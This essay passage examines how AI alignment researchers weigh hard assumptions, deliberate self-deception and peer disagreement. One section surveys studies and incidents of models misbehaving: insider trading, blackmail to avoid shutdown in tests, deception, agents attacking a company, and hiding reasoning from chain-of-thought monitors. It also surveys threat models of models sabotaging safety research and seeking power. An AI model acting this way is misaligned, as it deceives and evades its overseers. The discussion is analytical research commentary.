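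We can't tell whether this group did better because of experience, pessimism or luck. A habitual pessimist would have looked well calibrated on these levels even without knowing how to solve them.

Another reader objected that if the exercise shows that people reason badly about unfamiliar systems, perhaps we should distrust arguments that AI will go badly as much as plans to make it go well. That seems partly right, since pessimistic arguments also involve long chains of reasoning without feedback. But the participants erred in one direction, overrating the assumptions their plans depended on, and this should worry anyone who has a plan. Arnold has more hope for researchers who list their basic assumptions and think through what they would do if these were false.

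### What today's AI systems say about the hard part

In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about the assumption that failures will be visible early enough to correct. Most who accepted it thought the evidence supported it. They didn't argue that everyone was doomed otherwise.

One of them is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he quit his job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* he argues that today's tools will probably be enough, though he isn't fully convinced. Models learn what people consider good and bad from the human text they train on, and further training pushes them towards the good. If one model is aligned, it can help people supervise a slightly more capable one, and so on.

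Some of his evidence comes from experiments in which models misbehaved. In one, a model acting as a stock trader received an illegal tip, came under pressure from its colleagues, and bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had reasonably inferred that its bosses wanted this. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions clearly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they clearly encouraged it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read the model's internal activity, and the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

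The objection he takes most seriously is that models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide takeover plans in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and that nobody has seen them scheming there to take over. He also thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because no new model will be so far ahead of the others that one failure is fatal.

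Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods for weaknesses, disagrees mostly about the future. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he calls most current models pretty well aligned. But he argues that developers have so far faced only the easy versions of the problem, because people can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Developers will lose this way of finding mistakes when models do things too complicated for people to follow.

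At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger had given probabilities to three ways in which models might come to have bad goals:

- **Training on text alone produces a model with goals of its own.** He gave this a 5–10% chance of being catastrophic, and has since lowered it to 1–5% because much larger models have shown no sign of it.
- **Reward-based training brings out a bad character that the model picked up from text.** He gave this 10–15%. Developers have met it, but in forms that were easy to detect.
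- **Training on long tasks in the real world, like running a company, produces a model that seeks power.** He gave this 20–25%. Such tasks reward gathering money and influence. With enough of this training, a model could become an agent with long-term goals, and it would then have a reason to fake good behaviour so that training didn't change them. He thinks this has hardly been put to the test, because developers haven't yet done much training of this kind.

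He was right to lower the first number in response to evidence, but the change doesn't affect his overall worry much. If the three dangers are independent and we take the middle of each range, his 2024 estimates give about a 37% chance that at least one is catastrophic. Lowering the first from 7.5% to 3% reduces that chance to about 34%.

Hubinger disputed the claim that developers can fail many times. He argued that a misaligned model wouldn't need to seize power itself, because developers will use it to help build its successor. If it quietly sabotaged their safety research, it could pass its goals on, and nobody would learn from the failure. He also argued that the gap between one model and the next is growing, which would make it harder for each to supervise the next. Another researcher answered that this depends on how the gap is measured. The length of the tasks that models can do has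 grown exponentially, but scores based on how often one model beats another have risen roughly linearly. Nobody has shown which of these measures tracks the difficulty of supervision.

Garriga-Alonso assumes that failures will stay visible and that each generation of models will be able to check the next. Hubinger assumes that the hard cases differ in kind from those developers have met. His assumption has a weakness too, because someone who holds it can dismiss any good news as coming from the easy cases. He partly avoids this by saying what kind of training would produce the third danger and by proposing that researchers deliberately create it in small models to study it.

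Some of the evidence from 2025 favours Garriga-Alonso. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he had been nervous enough early in 2025 to write an internal memo, which hadn't aged well. Anthropic has one AI system try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. By this measure, its models improved a good deal between May and November. The rate of one kind of misbehaviour, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fell to essentially zero in tests from September onwards. The measure is the company's own, and Leike calls it very imperfect. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, though he thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement.

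Leike still says that researchers are working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. He hopes that instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves, they can build a model about as good as they are at alignment research, while they can still check its work, and then let it take over. One reader objected that many copies of one model would make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. The plan therefore also rests on a hard assumption, but people can test parts of it now by planting mistakes in a model's research and seeing who finds them.

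Evidence from later in 2026 is less favourable to the optimists. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned in training. This counts against the argument from the stock-trading experiment, because clear instructions may prevent only the misbehaviour that someone thought to mention.

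Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wrote that the company was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' chains of thought, because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. Garriga-Alonso's answer to the most serious objection depended on being able to see that reasoning. Even if he was right about the models he had in mind, his answer will be less convincing for later ones.

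Pachocki also reported progress, saying that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Weeks later, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026), OpenAI scrapped the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Both sides can cite this as evidence. The developers caught the failure before release, as Garriga-Alonso would expect. But the successor to a better-aligned model had turned out badly, and they caught it only because it failed the tests.

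This evidence makes it fairly safe to assume that developers can reduce the kinds of misbehaviour they can recognise in systems like today's, but not that they can reduce the kinds they can't recognise. Their methods for recognising misbehaviour also seem to be getting weaker. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly describes models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough for the higher stakes.

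Researchers don't have to settle this to decide what to work on. Suppose a project would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 5 points if Hubinger's third danger is real, and would achieve nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks there is a 22% chance that the danger is real should value the project at 1.1 points, and might reasonably prefer it to one certain to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 point. Someone who puts the chance at 4% should value it at only 0.2 points, and has a good reason to do something else, as Garriga-Alonso did.

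## Deliberate self-deception as an aid to work, and its costs

A researcher may conclude that a project with a 10% chance of success is the best use of her time, but be unable to bring herself to start it. Some people think this is a good reason to believe something false on purpose. One LessWrong writer asked who would be more motivated to think about mathematics, someone who feels a duty to become smarter or a naive student convinced he has the answer to some problem and lacks only the proof. The student will probably put in more hours, and he may learn a good deal before he finds out he was wrong.

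### Compartments and trained intuitions

Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, defended such methods at length in *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014). He began by observing that people can't directly decide how motivated to be. In his example, a young woman practices the sitar only because she wants to be a rock star. She cuts corners, and her songs are trite. If she came to love the music for its own sake, she would play constantly and be more likely to become famous. Her desire for fame therefore gives her a reason to change what she cares about.

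Soares had mostly left his own goals alone, but he used two techniques that involve false beliefs.

He called the first "intentional compartmentalization". He thought it moderately likely that, with enough effort, he could understand any idea another person had ever had. When he studied something far beyond him, he entered a frame of mind in which this was certain, and found the difficulty less oppressive. Another such belief was "My Willpower Does Not Deplete", which he repeated when he felt like stopping. He reported that it worked much better than the more accurate "My Willpower is Not Depleted Yet", though he still stopped when he was really tired. He advised anyone who tried this to keep checking the false beliefs against their actual ones, and to be very careful not to let the false ones spread.

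If someone had interrupted him to offer a bet, he would presumably have given his honest odds. Compartmentalizing in this way is therefore close to accepting a premise for an afternoon, although one can accept a premise without feeling sure of it.

The second technique, "willful inconsistency", goes further. Soares trained his intuitions to constantly hold a belief that he explicitly rejected. He had done this only twice, once for his work on AI risk. His considered view was that a disaster from badly designed AI was one possibility among many, that the timescale was decades, and that MIRI's research might turn out not to matter. His gut feeling was that the disaster would arrive in fifteen years.

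Soares wanted this feeling because he thought people should specialise. Suppose the world ought to spend 30% of its effort on problem A, 25% on problem B, and the rest on eight smaller problems. It is much more efficient for 30% of researchers to work only on A than for every researcher to spend 30% of her time on it. But a researcher who has chosen A knows that B is nearly as important, and keeps wanting to work on everything at once. Soares found that the imaginary deadline stopped this urge. He also thought the stakes really were enormous, and that a false deadline made him feel them as strongly as his calculations implied he should.

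He warned that the technique could cause guilt, intense stress and a lot of inner conflict, and didn't recommend it. He thought he could manage it because he was in a good state of mind and could retrain his intuitions if he had to.

Soares has since disclaimed the post in a note at the top. He writes that his past self wasn't skilled enough to keep what was good in the techniques and discard the rest, and that people can get all the benefits "without once compromising your epistemics", meaning without believing anything false. He doesn't explain how in the note. The disclaimer is based on his own experience, as the original advice was, so it can't show that everyone could do without the techniques. But he no longer says that he hasn't found an effective alternative, which was part of his original case.

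His false belief was about how urgent the problem was. He didn't train himself to believe that MIRI's research would work, so his example gives little support to a researcher who wants to feel sure of a hard assumption. Fifteen years from the post is 2029, and his gut feeling may yet prove more accurate than he thought. If it does, he was lucky, because he chose the deadline for its effect on him.

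### Belief that helps to make itself true

William James made an older and more respectable case for believing ahead of the evidence in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied that some facts come about only if people believe in them first. A man who waits for proof that someone likes him before he shows any warmth will probably never be liked. A few robbers can loot a whole train of brave passengers, because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists and doesn't trust the others to join in.

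In *Is Life Worth Living?* James imagines a climber who can escape a mountainside only by a terrible leap. She will probably make it if she trusts herself, but if she broods on the uncertainty she will hesitate, tremble and fall. James concludes that she should believe what she needs to believe.

Some of this confidence is perfectly honest. Suppose that her chance of making the leap depends on her confidence c like this:

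chance of success = 0.3 + 0.5 × c.

If she gives herself a 20% chance, her real chance is 40%, so she is too pessimistic. Once she notices this, she has good evidence for being more confident, and her confidence can rise until it matches her real chance at 60%. Becoming certain would raise her real chance to 80%, which is a large benefit, but her certainty would be a false belief because she would still fall one time in five.

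Certainty looks harmless in James's example because the climber has no other way down. Suppose she could instead wait for a rescue party that has a 90% chance of reaching her in time. If she is 60% confident that she can make the jump, she waits. If she has made herself certain, she jumps, without realizing that her chance of survival is ten percentage points lower than if she had waited.

Yudkowsky accepts the honest part of this. In the discussion under his post *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive*, he says that a person can believe she is someone who keeps going in adversity, if she has enough potential for the belief to come true once she holds it. Another commenter contrasts this with telling yourself that you are attractive, which may make it slightly more true but wouldn't justify much confidence.

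James's argument applies to whether an alignment researcher will finish a proof, which is partly up to her, but not to whether her training method will carry over to very capable systems. For that question, the coefficient of c in the formula is zero. James recognized this limit when he wrote that in dealing with nature, people are "recorders, not makers, of the truth", and he thought scientists should weigh the evidence impartially. Princeton University's notes on *The Will to Believe* extend this to engineering, where the choices can be momentous but evidence should guide them as far as possible.

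A defender of confidence could object that James had ordinary science in mind, in which there is seldom any hurry. He thought people may let their feelings decide a question when both answers are live possibilities for them, they can't avoid choosing, a lot is at stake, and evidence can't settle it. A hard assumption in alignment research may meet all these conditions. The researcher has to spend the next five years on something, and she can't wait to see how future systems behave.

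She still has to choose what to work on, but she can do that at any credence. James tended to treat choosing and believing as the same thing. He measured belief by willingness to act, and said that a chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis "believes in it to that extent". By that standard, a researcher who accepts a premise she thinks is 10% likely already believes it a little, and she needs no further belief to do the work. He also said that if we refuse to believe the room is getting cold, we must leave the windows open, but someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a cold night can still shut them.

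The train robbery does fit one kind of assumption about AI. Whether companies will slow down together, for example, depends partly on whether each expects the others to. But a single researcher hardly changes the odds by privately convincing herself that they will, just as it wouldn't help much if only one passenger trusted the rest.

James thought that a man with no interest in the result would make a hopeless investigator, and that the best investigator combines an eager interest in one side with an equally keen fear of deceiving himself. This is a reason for a researcher to want her hypothesis to be true, which she can do even if she thinks it has a 10% chance of being true.

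### Whether confidence improves the work

In the discussion under *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, one commenter said that people who overestimate their ability accomplish more than people who judge it correctly, and called the evidence for this overwhelming. The commenter cited the psychologist Richard Wiseman's research on luck, which they took to show that people who expect to be lucky notice more opportunities. Their main example was a golfer who plays better when she pictures every shot as a hole in one than when she pictures an average shot, even though most of her shots won't be holes in one.

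Comparing confident people with unconfident ones can't establish whether confidence improves work, because success also makes people confident. Someone who has solved ten hard problems has good reason to expect to solve the eleventh. An experimenter would have to raise confidence in some people chosen at random, leave the others alone, and measure both how well and how long everyone worked. An effect on hours alone wouldn't settle much, since the student with the imaginary proof would also work long hours.

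Stories about bold founders and executives can also mislead because they tend to be about the most successful ones. Suppose that a hundred overconfident founders each back a venture with a 10% chance of making £50 million, while a hundred careful ones each back a venture with an 80% chance of making £10 million. On average the overconfident founders make £5 million and the careful ones £8 million. But about ten people end up with £50 million, and they are all overconfident. A journalist who interviews only the richest founders will conclude that overconfidence increases earnings.

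Other people might still benefit from the overconfident founders, if the few ventures that succeed produce inventions everyone can use. The same may be true of researchers who pursue long shots. A research field would then have reason to want some overconfident people, but that doesn't give any of them a reason to believe her own project will work.

Extra effort is also worth less than it seems if it goes into the wrong project. If inflated confidence makes a researcher work 20% longer, but her project is half as valuable as the best one open to her, she produces 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 of what she would have produced by working her usual hours on the best project. Longer hours may not make up for a poor choice, because she can work only so many of them and the project could be worth nothing.

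This is probably why golf is a poor guide. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that a golfer can aim for a hole in one without predicting it. Another thought that even real delusions were fairly safe for golfers, but became a problem for neurosurgeons and people who program powerful AI. A golfer's job doesn't require her to work out whether golf balls can fly. She also sees within seconds where the ball went, and a bad shot adds a stroke to her score.

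Soares's own examples support false belief less than they seem to. His willpower mantra relied on ego depletion, the theory that using willpower leaves a person with less of it for a while. Soares believed the theory, but also thought the effect was weaker in people who don't believe in it. The theory has since become doubtful, because many laboratories following a shared plan tried to reproduce the effect and found little or nothing. People do get tired, but if willpower doesn't run down in the way the theory claimed, the belief in his compartment was closer to the truth than the one outside it, and he could have had the benefit by changing his mind.

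He also recommended choosing something harmless, like drinking more water, and telling oneself that it helps, because placebos work even on people who know they are placebos. If that is right, those people benefit without being fooled.

### Choosing which truths to avoid

In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, Yudkowsky objects that nobody can choose self-deception well. To decide whether a false belief would be good for her, a person needs to know what would happen if she held it. Once she knows that, she also knows the truth and would have to forget it, but if she decides without finding out, she is choosing blindly.

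His example is a driver who overrates his skill, so he doesn't worry or wear a seat belt. This may go well for years. Whether the peace of mind is worth the danger depends on how likely he is to crash, and therefore on how well he really drives, which he would rather not know.

The researcher has the same problem. Suppose that believing firmly in her assumption would keep her on the project for two more years. Those could be the best two years of her career if the assumption has a 60% chance of being true, but they are probably wasted if it has a 2% chance. She can't tell which case she is in without estimating the chance as honestly as she can, and she would then have to deceive herself despite knowing the estimate.

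One reply is that she might know the usual effects of a bias without knowing the truth in her own case. An experienced coach could tell her that people at her stage generally underrate themselves and do better when they stop, and she could act on that. This seems right, but the coach has then given her a reason to be more confident, so she is hardly deceiving herself.

The other reply is that Soares kept his explicit estimate of the danger from AI and changed only his gut feeling, so he could do the calculation first and consult it again afterwards. Yudkowsky's argument works best against replacing a belief completely and is much weaker against holding two at once, which he doubted people could do deliberately.

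His doubts on that point deserve some caution. In the earlier post he says that nobody can make herself believe the sky is green by an act of will. In *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive* he admits that he said this partly because he hoped that readers who thought self-deception was impossible would be worse at it. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was trying to deceive himself about this, and that he probably had the usual human capacity for self-deception. Yudkowsky answered that he had only ruled out doing it *deliberately*. Hanson replied that people act more or less deliberately, so they could still deceive themselves in less deliberate ways. Hanson seems to be right, since the researcher who drifted from 10% to 64% by making excuses for her results never decided to do so.

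### Predicting when it will help

The defender of confidence in the 2021 exchange had a related objection, that nobody can predict when self-deception will help.

Suppose that a comforting false belief saves a researcher ten hours on 30% of the occasions when she uses it, and costs her twenty hours on the rest. If she could pick out the good occasions she would always come out ahead. If she can't, she loses an average of

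0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 hours each time.

To test whether a small self-deception helps her work, she could toss a coin every morning for two months, repeat the mantra about willpower only on days when it lands heads, and compare how much she wrote with and without it. This would give her some evidence about whether the mantra helps with tedious work. She can't run the same test on hard assumptions, because she will hold only a few of them in her career. The defender's objection is therefore strongest for the beliefs that matter most to the research.

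Another LessWrong commenter advised people never to try to deceive themselves, because someone who finds a clever reason to do it has more likely made a mistake than found a real exception. When somebody asked about a patient with a possibly life-threatening disease who might benefit from a placebo, the commenter replied that they hadn't said the costs *always* outweigh the benefits. The two statements are compatible, because a rule against self-deception can be good even if following it is occasionally wrong, as long as the person tempted to break it is bad at recognising those occasions.

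### Leaks

Soares's techniques depend on confining a false belief to its intended use. One person who used similar methods has described in unusual detail how this can go wrong.

They had always been late because they underestimated how long everything would take. Then they learned to look at a deadline, fix an earlier one in their mind, and forget the original. They would turn up for what they thought was a 2:00 flight and find that it left at 2:30. It took them about three months to notice what they were doing. They began to finish projects on time, and only disasters made them late. They worried that they might walk out of a meeting, thinking the other person wasn't coming, so for important appointments they scheduled notes to themselves that arrived at the false time and revealed that they had ten minutes left.

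This is close to the best case for deliberate self-deception, because the false belief was narrow and useful and had a built-in safeguard. They still gave it up because of its effect on the rest of their thinking. Since they sometimes suppressed uncomfortable observations on purpose, they had to pause each time one came up and decide whether to examine it. They came to think that this pause had been making them lose other observations.

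Soon after giving it up, they felt a small stab of discomfort when their partner asked them for something. The partner had been saying for months that they seemed to resent such requests, and they had sincerely denied it. They now saw that the partner was right. They also began noticing and following up moments of confusion several times a day, up from a couple of times a week. The downside was that they were sometimes late again.

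We should be careful with this evidence because it comes from one person comparing two periods of their own life, and someone who has just resolved to notice confusion will notice more of it whatever else has changed. A defender of the techniques replied that many people reason better than he does but get much less done because they lack stamina. But he added that he couldn't be sure his methods made him productive, which might be due to luck or his genes.

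A research project seems a particularly bad place to stop questioning an assumption. The most valuable result of the year may be a small oddity in the data that doesn't fit it. If the researcher has resolved not to question the assumption, she has to decide very quickly whether investigating the oddity would break that resolution.

Trained intuitions can affect decisions more directly. Suppose a researcher explicitly gives a 60% chance that dangerous AI is more than twenty years away, but has trained her intuition to expect it in fifteen. By her explicit estimate, a project that needs twenty years has a 60% chance of being ready in time, but it feels useless to her. She may never compare it with other projects, because she chooses what to think about largely by what feels worthwhile. Soares acknowledged that people act on their intuitions whenever they aren't paying attention.

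One benefit of compartmentalizing beliefs is that it can limit the damage from a false belief a person already has. *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* points out that someone who believes in hell but rarely thinks about it behaves quite normally, while someone who worked out all the consequences might let fear of hell govern everything she did. Suddenly ending the compartmentalization can therefore be risky. This is a weak reason to adopt another false belief and compartmentalize it. The same post argues that people compartmentalize without planning to, because they find some conclusions rewarding. For instance, a scientist who values doing important work will enjoy concluding that her latest theory is important enough to spend her career on.

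### Finding mistakes later

Inflated confidence also makes a researcher slower to give up on a bad idea. Suppose she runs a series of tests on a hypothesis. Each failed test halves the odds that it is true, and she will stop once its probability falls below 10%. The evidence justifies starting at 20%, but she has talked herself into starting at 80%. The table shows what she would believe after each failure from each starting point.

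| Failed tests | Starting at 20% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 67% |
| 2 | 6% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 6% |

If she inflates her numbers, she stops after six failures instead of two. If each test takes three months, she spends an extra year on the hypothesis. After the fifth failure she would still tell a funder that it has an 11% chance, when the probability based on her evidence is below 1%.

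Weaker tests make the delay much longer, and tests of hard assumptions are usually weak. If each failure reduces the odds by only a tenth, the honest researcher stops after 8 failures and the overconfident one after 35. This optimistically assumes that the overconfident researcher counts every failure properly. If she explains away every second one, she needs about twice as many failures before she stops.

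The overconfident researcher's persistence does make her less likely to abandon a true hypothesis, however. Suppose that a true hypothesis fails each test half the time and a false one always fails, which is one way for a failure to halve the odds. The honest researcher, who stops after two failures, will then abandon a true hypothesis a quarter of the time, while the overconfident one, who stops after six, will do so only once in 64 times. Since the hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, the honest researcher has a 15% chance of confirming it and runs an average of 1.9 tests. The overconfident one has a 19.7% chance and runs an average of 5.2.

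If the discovery is valuable enough, a 4.7-percentage-point better chance of making it could well be worth 3.3 more tests. Perhaps this is what people mean when they say that great discoveries need stubborn believers, but the researcher can be that stubborn without believing anything false. She can keep her 20% estimate and decide to stop at 0.5% instead of 10%. She will then run the same six tests as the overconfident researcher, who makes the same trade without having decided to. Because she chose the limit herself, she knows how many more tests her persistence takes, and she can change the limit if a better project comes along.

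### Flattery from AI assistants

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 could also become overconfident without choosing to. Many of them discussed their ideas with AI assistants, which tend to flatter, partly because the people who rate their answers in training often prefer to be agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it had made the model too flattering. That flattery was extreme enough to notice easily, but milder flattery is harder to distinguish from deserved praise.

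Suppose that an assistant praises 95% of good research plans and 85% of bad ones. Its praise should hardly affect a researcher who gives her plan a 10% chance. Her odds go from 1:9 to

(1/9) × (0.95 / 0.85) ≈ 0.124,

which is a probability of 11%. Now suppose that she responds as if the praise came from a demanding colleague, who praises 60% of good plans and only 10% of bad ones. That would multiply her odds by six and take her to 40%. The assistant writes fluently and seems to know the literature, so this is an easy mistake to make. She may also ask it again the next day in different words and treat the answer as a second opinion, when it comes from the same model with the same habits.

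She did not intend to deceive herself. She might have gone to the assistant to check her ideas, as people worried about overconfidence advise each other to do. Wanting good news could still have influenced how many times she asked and which answers she remembered.

Telling the assistant to be harsh doesn't help much. If it then criticises 95% of bad plans and 85% of good ones, its criticism is as uninformative as its praise was. A researcher would do better to ask for something she can check without trusting its judgement, such as a step in her argument that doesn't follow or an experiment that should fail if her assumption is true. Under the stopping rule from the last example, a researcher whose honest initial estimate is 10% gives up after one failed test, but she runs three if flattery has raised her estimate to 40%.

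## Disagreement and confidence in a research community

The researcher could also take her plan to colleagues, who are less likely than an AI assistant to flatter her. Some will tell her she is wrong. The defender in the 2021 exchange thought their disagreement alone should sway her "not at all" if she has a good gears-level model.

### Arguments and authority

The defender relied on a principle that Yudkowsky set out in a 2007 post, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In one example, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and another from a teenage delinquent. Neither gives any reasons, so Arthur sensibly trusts the geologist more. But if two people explain in full why they believe surprising things about physics, Arthur can judge the explanations, and the speakers' reputations should matter much less.

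An expert's opinion is evidence because true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. Once someone has the argument itself, the opinion adds nothing:

P(claim given the argument and the opinion) = P(claim given the argument)

Similarly, someone who can see that a pavement is wet learns nothing more about whether it is slippery from hearing that it rained.

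This holds only if she has understood the whole argument and weighed it correctly. Yudkowsky conceded that in practice nobody can completely stop relying on authority. An expert may know of contrary evidence that the argument leaves out, and may have the experience to judge a step that a newcomer can't.

Suppose the researcher is 90% sure that a long argument of hers has no serious gap. A careful colleague reads it and tells her, without saying why, that it doesn't work. He would say this 80% of the time if there were a gap and 10% of the time if there weren't. The odds that her argument is sound fall from 9:1 to

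9 × (0.1 / 0.8) = 9/8,

which is a probability of about 53%. The bare fact that he disagrees should therefore sway her a good deal. If he then explains his objection and she finds that he misread a definition on page four, she can go back to something near 90%, because she now knows where his disagreement came from. The principle works well at this stage. But if she had ignored his disagreement from the start, she would have had little reason to ask him about it.

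A researcher who has checked a theorem several times has almost no reason to lower her confidence when others disagree. But alignment researchers disagree mostly about hard assumptions, and nobody has a complete argument for or against any of those.

### Equal weight and holding firm

Philosophers have written a lot about how a person should respond when someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning disagrees with her. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends the "equal weight view", that she should give the peer's judgement the same weight as her own. In his main example, two friends with equally good records at judging horse races watch a close finish, and each thinks a different horse won. It seems obvious that neither should be more than about 50% confident in their own answer.

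Elga also argued against favouring oneself. Suppose that one friend gives herself a 70% chance of being right whenever the two disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about seventy, and could conclude that she is the better judge. This would be absurd, because she has not learned who won any of the races, only that she and her friend often disagree.

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Thomas Kelly defended holding firm when peers disagree. One of his examples was Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two, which has for decades divided philosophers who know all the standard arguments. He pointed out that the number of people who disagree can depend on accidents. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side of a dispute, the survivors would all agree, but their arguments would be no better. Kelly also thought that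 when two peers disagree, their opinions cancel out as evidence, leaving only the original evidence, so whoever judged it correctly may keep her view.

But both of them will think they judged it correctly. Kelly could reply that one of them did, and that a rule can be correct even if people sometimes misapply it. That may be true, but it doesn't help the researcher work out which one she is. Kelly later gave peers' opinions more weight, as one part of the total evidence.

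The friends at the racecourse can compare their records, but alignment researchers have hardly any record on hard assumptions, so it is unclear who counts as a peer. Elga thought many real disputes have the same problem. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, so neither regards the other as equally reliable on the subject, and the equal weight view doesn't require either to move towards the other's opinion.

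This exception can make it too easy to dismiss people. The MIRI researcher in the 2021 thread, who had described hiring partly for agreement, acknowledged that someone can use this method to choose colleagues who avoid the mistakes she understands, but not the ones she is making herself. A disagreement can show her that the other person is more competent, but she learns this only about as often as she changes her mind. If she otherwise judges people by whether they agree with her, she will find almost no peers who disagree.

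Estimates of AI risk can be hard to compare even when they look simple. In 2019 one alignment researcher gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. In 2022 another put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI at 10–20%, and in 2023 a well-known blogger put the chance that "we die" at around 33%. Only the first estimate is conditional on nobody making a special effort to prevent the danger. The three people were estimating different things, so averaging their numbers would not give a meaningful estimate of any of them.

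When informed opponents dispute a hard assumption, it seems right for a researcher to move some way towards their view, and halfway is a reasonable starting point if she can't say what they have missed. This need not stop her working. If she gave an assumption an 80% chance of being true and an equally able colleague gave it 20%, she might move to 50% and still accept it as a premise for the next three months.

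### Learning from informed opponents

The critic's more practical reason for talking to people who disagree was that a person learns faster that way. The critic imagined a population split evenly between supporters and opponents of "Skub", a made-up cause. A supporter has probably seen more of the evidence for Skub than of the evidence against it. She will therefore learn more from a book against Skub than from one for it, and the book against it is more likely to change what she does.

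For example, suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and she knows seven of those in favour and three of those against. Each book contains five of its side's ten arguments, chosen at random. She can expect to learn 1.5 new arguments (5 × 0.3) from the favourable book and 3.5 (5 × 0.7) from the hostile one. The critic thought talking to an informed opponent would be even better, because the opponent can choose the arguments most likely to change her mind.

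The defender agreed that people can learn from opponents, but thought a researcher should choose someone who probably understands a part of the problem that she is missing, and should start the conversation with some idea of what she wants from it. The defender expected little from seeking out disagreement to fill a quota, and thought the critic was asking MIRI to do roughly that.

The reading example assumes she can understand every argument as soon as she sees it. The MIRI researcher thought disagreements about AI safety usually aren't like this, because the two sides don't share the concepts they need to state their disagreement. One person may describe a future AI system as an agent pursuing a goal, while another describes it as a collection of habits that training has reinforced. They can argue for an hour about whether the system will "want" to deceive people without finding a prediction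 they disagree on.

Suppose each hostile argument takes her three hours to understand and each friendly one takes an hour. She then gets 3.5 new arguments from the hostile book in fifteen hours and 1.5 from the friendly book in five, so she learns slightly more per hour from the friendly book (0.3 new arguments against 0.23). The hostile arguments might still be worth the extra time, since one of them could save her from spending five years on a mistake. But whether opponents are the most efficient teachers, as the critic claims, depends on how well the two sides understand each other.

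### Generating ideas and choosing between them

The MIRI researcher took a position between the other two. The researcher distinguished generating new hypotheses and tools from choosing between existing ones, and thought that disagreement helps much more with choosing.

Colleagues who share a person's assumptions can help her build on a new idea quickly, while someone who disputes the basics may keep her from getting any further. The researcher spent over 90% of their research time generating ideas and preferred to talk to people who disagreed with them only a little, whose comments they were more likely to be able to use. They would translate a colleague's idea into their own terms, even if this distorted it. They admitted that afterwards they often couldn't have passed an "ideological Turing test", meaning they couldn't have stated the colleague's view well enough to be mistaken for someone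 who held it.

Choosing between hypotheses requires the opposite habits. The researcher's example was estimating when very capable AI will arrive. Someone doing this needs to understand views far from her own as their supporters understand them, and a group of like-minded friends could do her real harm.

The researcher suspected, without much confidence, that among people of similar general ability, those who are better at generating ideas tend to be worse at deciding which ones to rely on. They also worried that judging idea generators by how often they are right would make them afraid of being wrong, and that they would then have fewer ideas. If so, a field should assess the two skills separately, and shouldn't ask its most inventive members to decide which of their own ideas to rely on.

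*What's so bad about echo chambers?* (2023) reports that some philosophers argue echo chambers are always bad for what their members know, while others think they can do good. The MIRI researcher's division between two tasks offers one way for both to be partly right. However, people can't easily switch between the tasks. The researcher described their own head as an especially strong echo chamber. When they left it to reconsider their plans, they usually produced nothing great, didn't change their mind, and eventually went back to what they had been doing.

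This suggests researchers should let others do some of the choosing. It also weakens the case for inflated belief, because the like-minded colleagues help by sharing a premise, and a group can work from a premise for an afternoon without any member believing it.

### Stubborn individuals and the good of the group

Another defence of overconfidence is that it benefits the field, even if it harms overconfident researchers. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made a version of this argument in *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research* (1963). He thought scientists learn their field's accepted framework rather dogmatically and resist alternatives. This frees them from arguing about foundations, so they can work on problems too detailed for anyone else to attempt. It also helps them notice when something is wrong, because only people with precise expectations can see that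 a result violates them.

Kuhn was describing mature sciences, whose frameworks have already solved many problems. Alignment research has no framework with such a record, so committing to one would be a much bigger gamble. His argument also favours having nearly everyone committed to the same approach, whereas people who praise stubborn individuals usually want somebody to keep working on an idea that everyone else has given up.

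If all the researchers in a field look at the same evidence and each works on the approach most likely to be right, they will all work on the same one. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that the field would often do better if some of them worked on an alternative.

Suppose that exactly one of two approaches is right, X with probability 0.7 and Y with probability 0.3. Each researcher on the right approach has an independent 30% chance of solving the problem, and researchers on the wrong one have no chance. If n researchers are on the right approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. With seven people on X and three on Y, the field's chance of success is

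0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁷) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 0.84.

The table compares several ways of dividing ten researchers.

| On X | On Y | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 68% |
| 9 | 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 2 | 81% |
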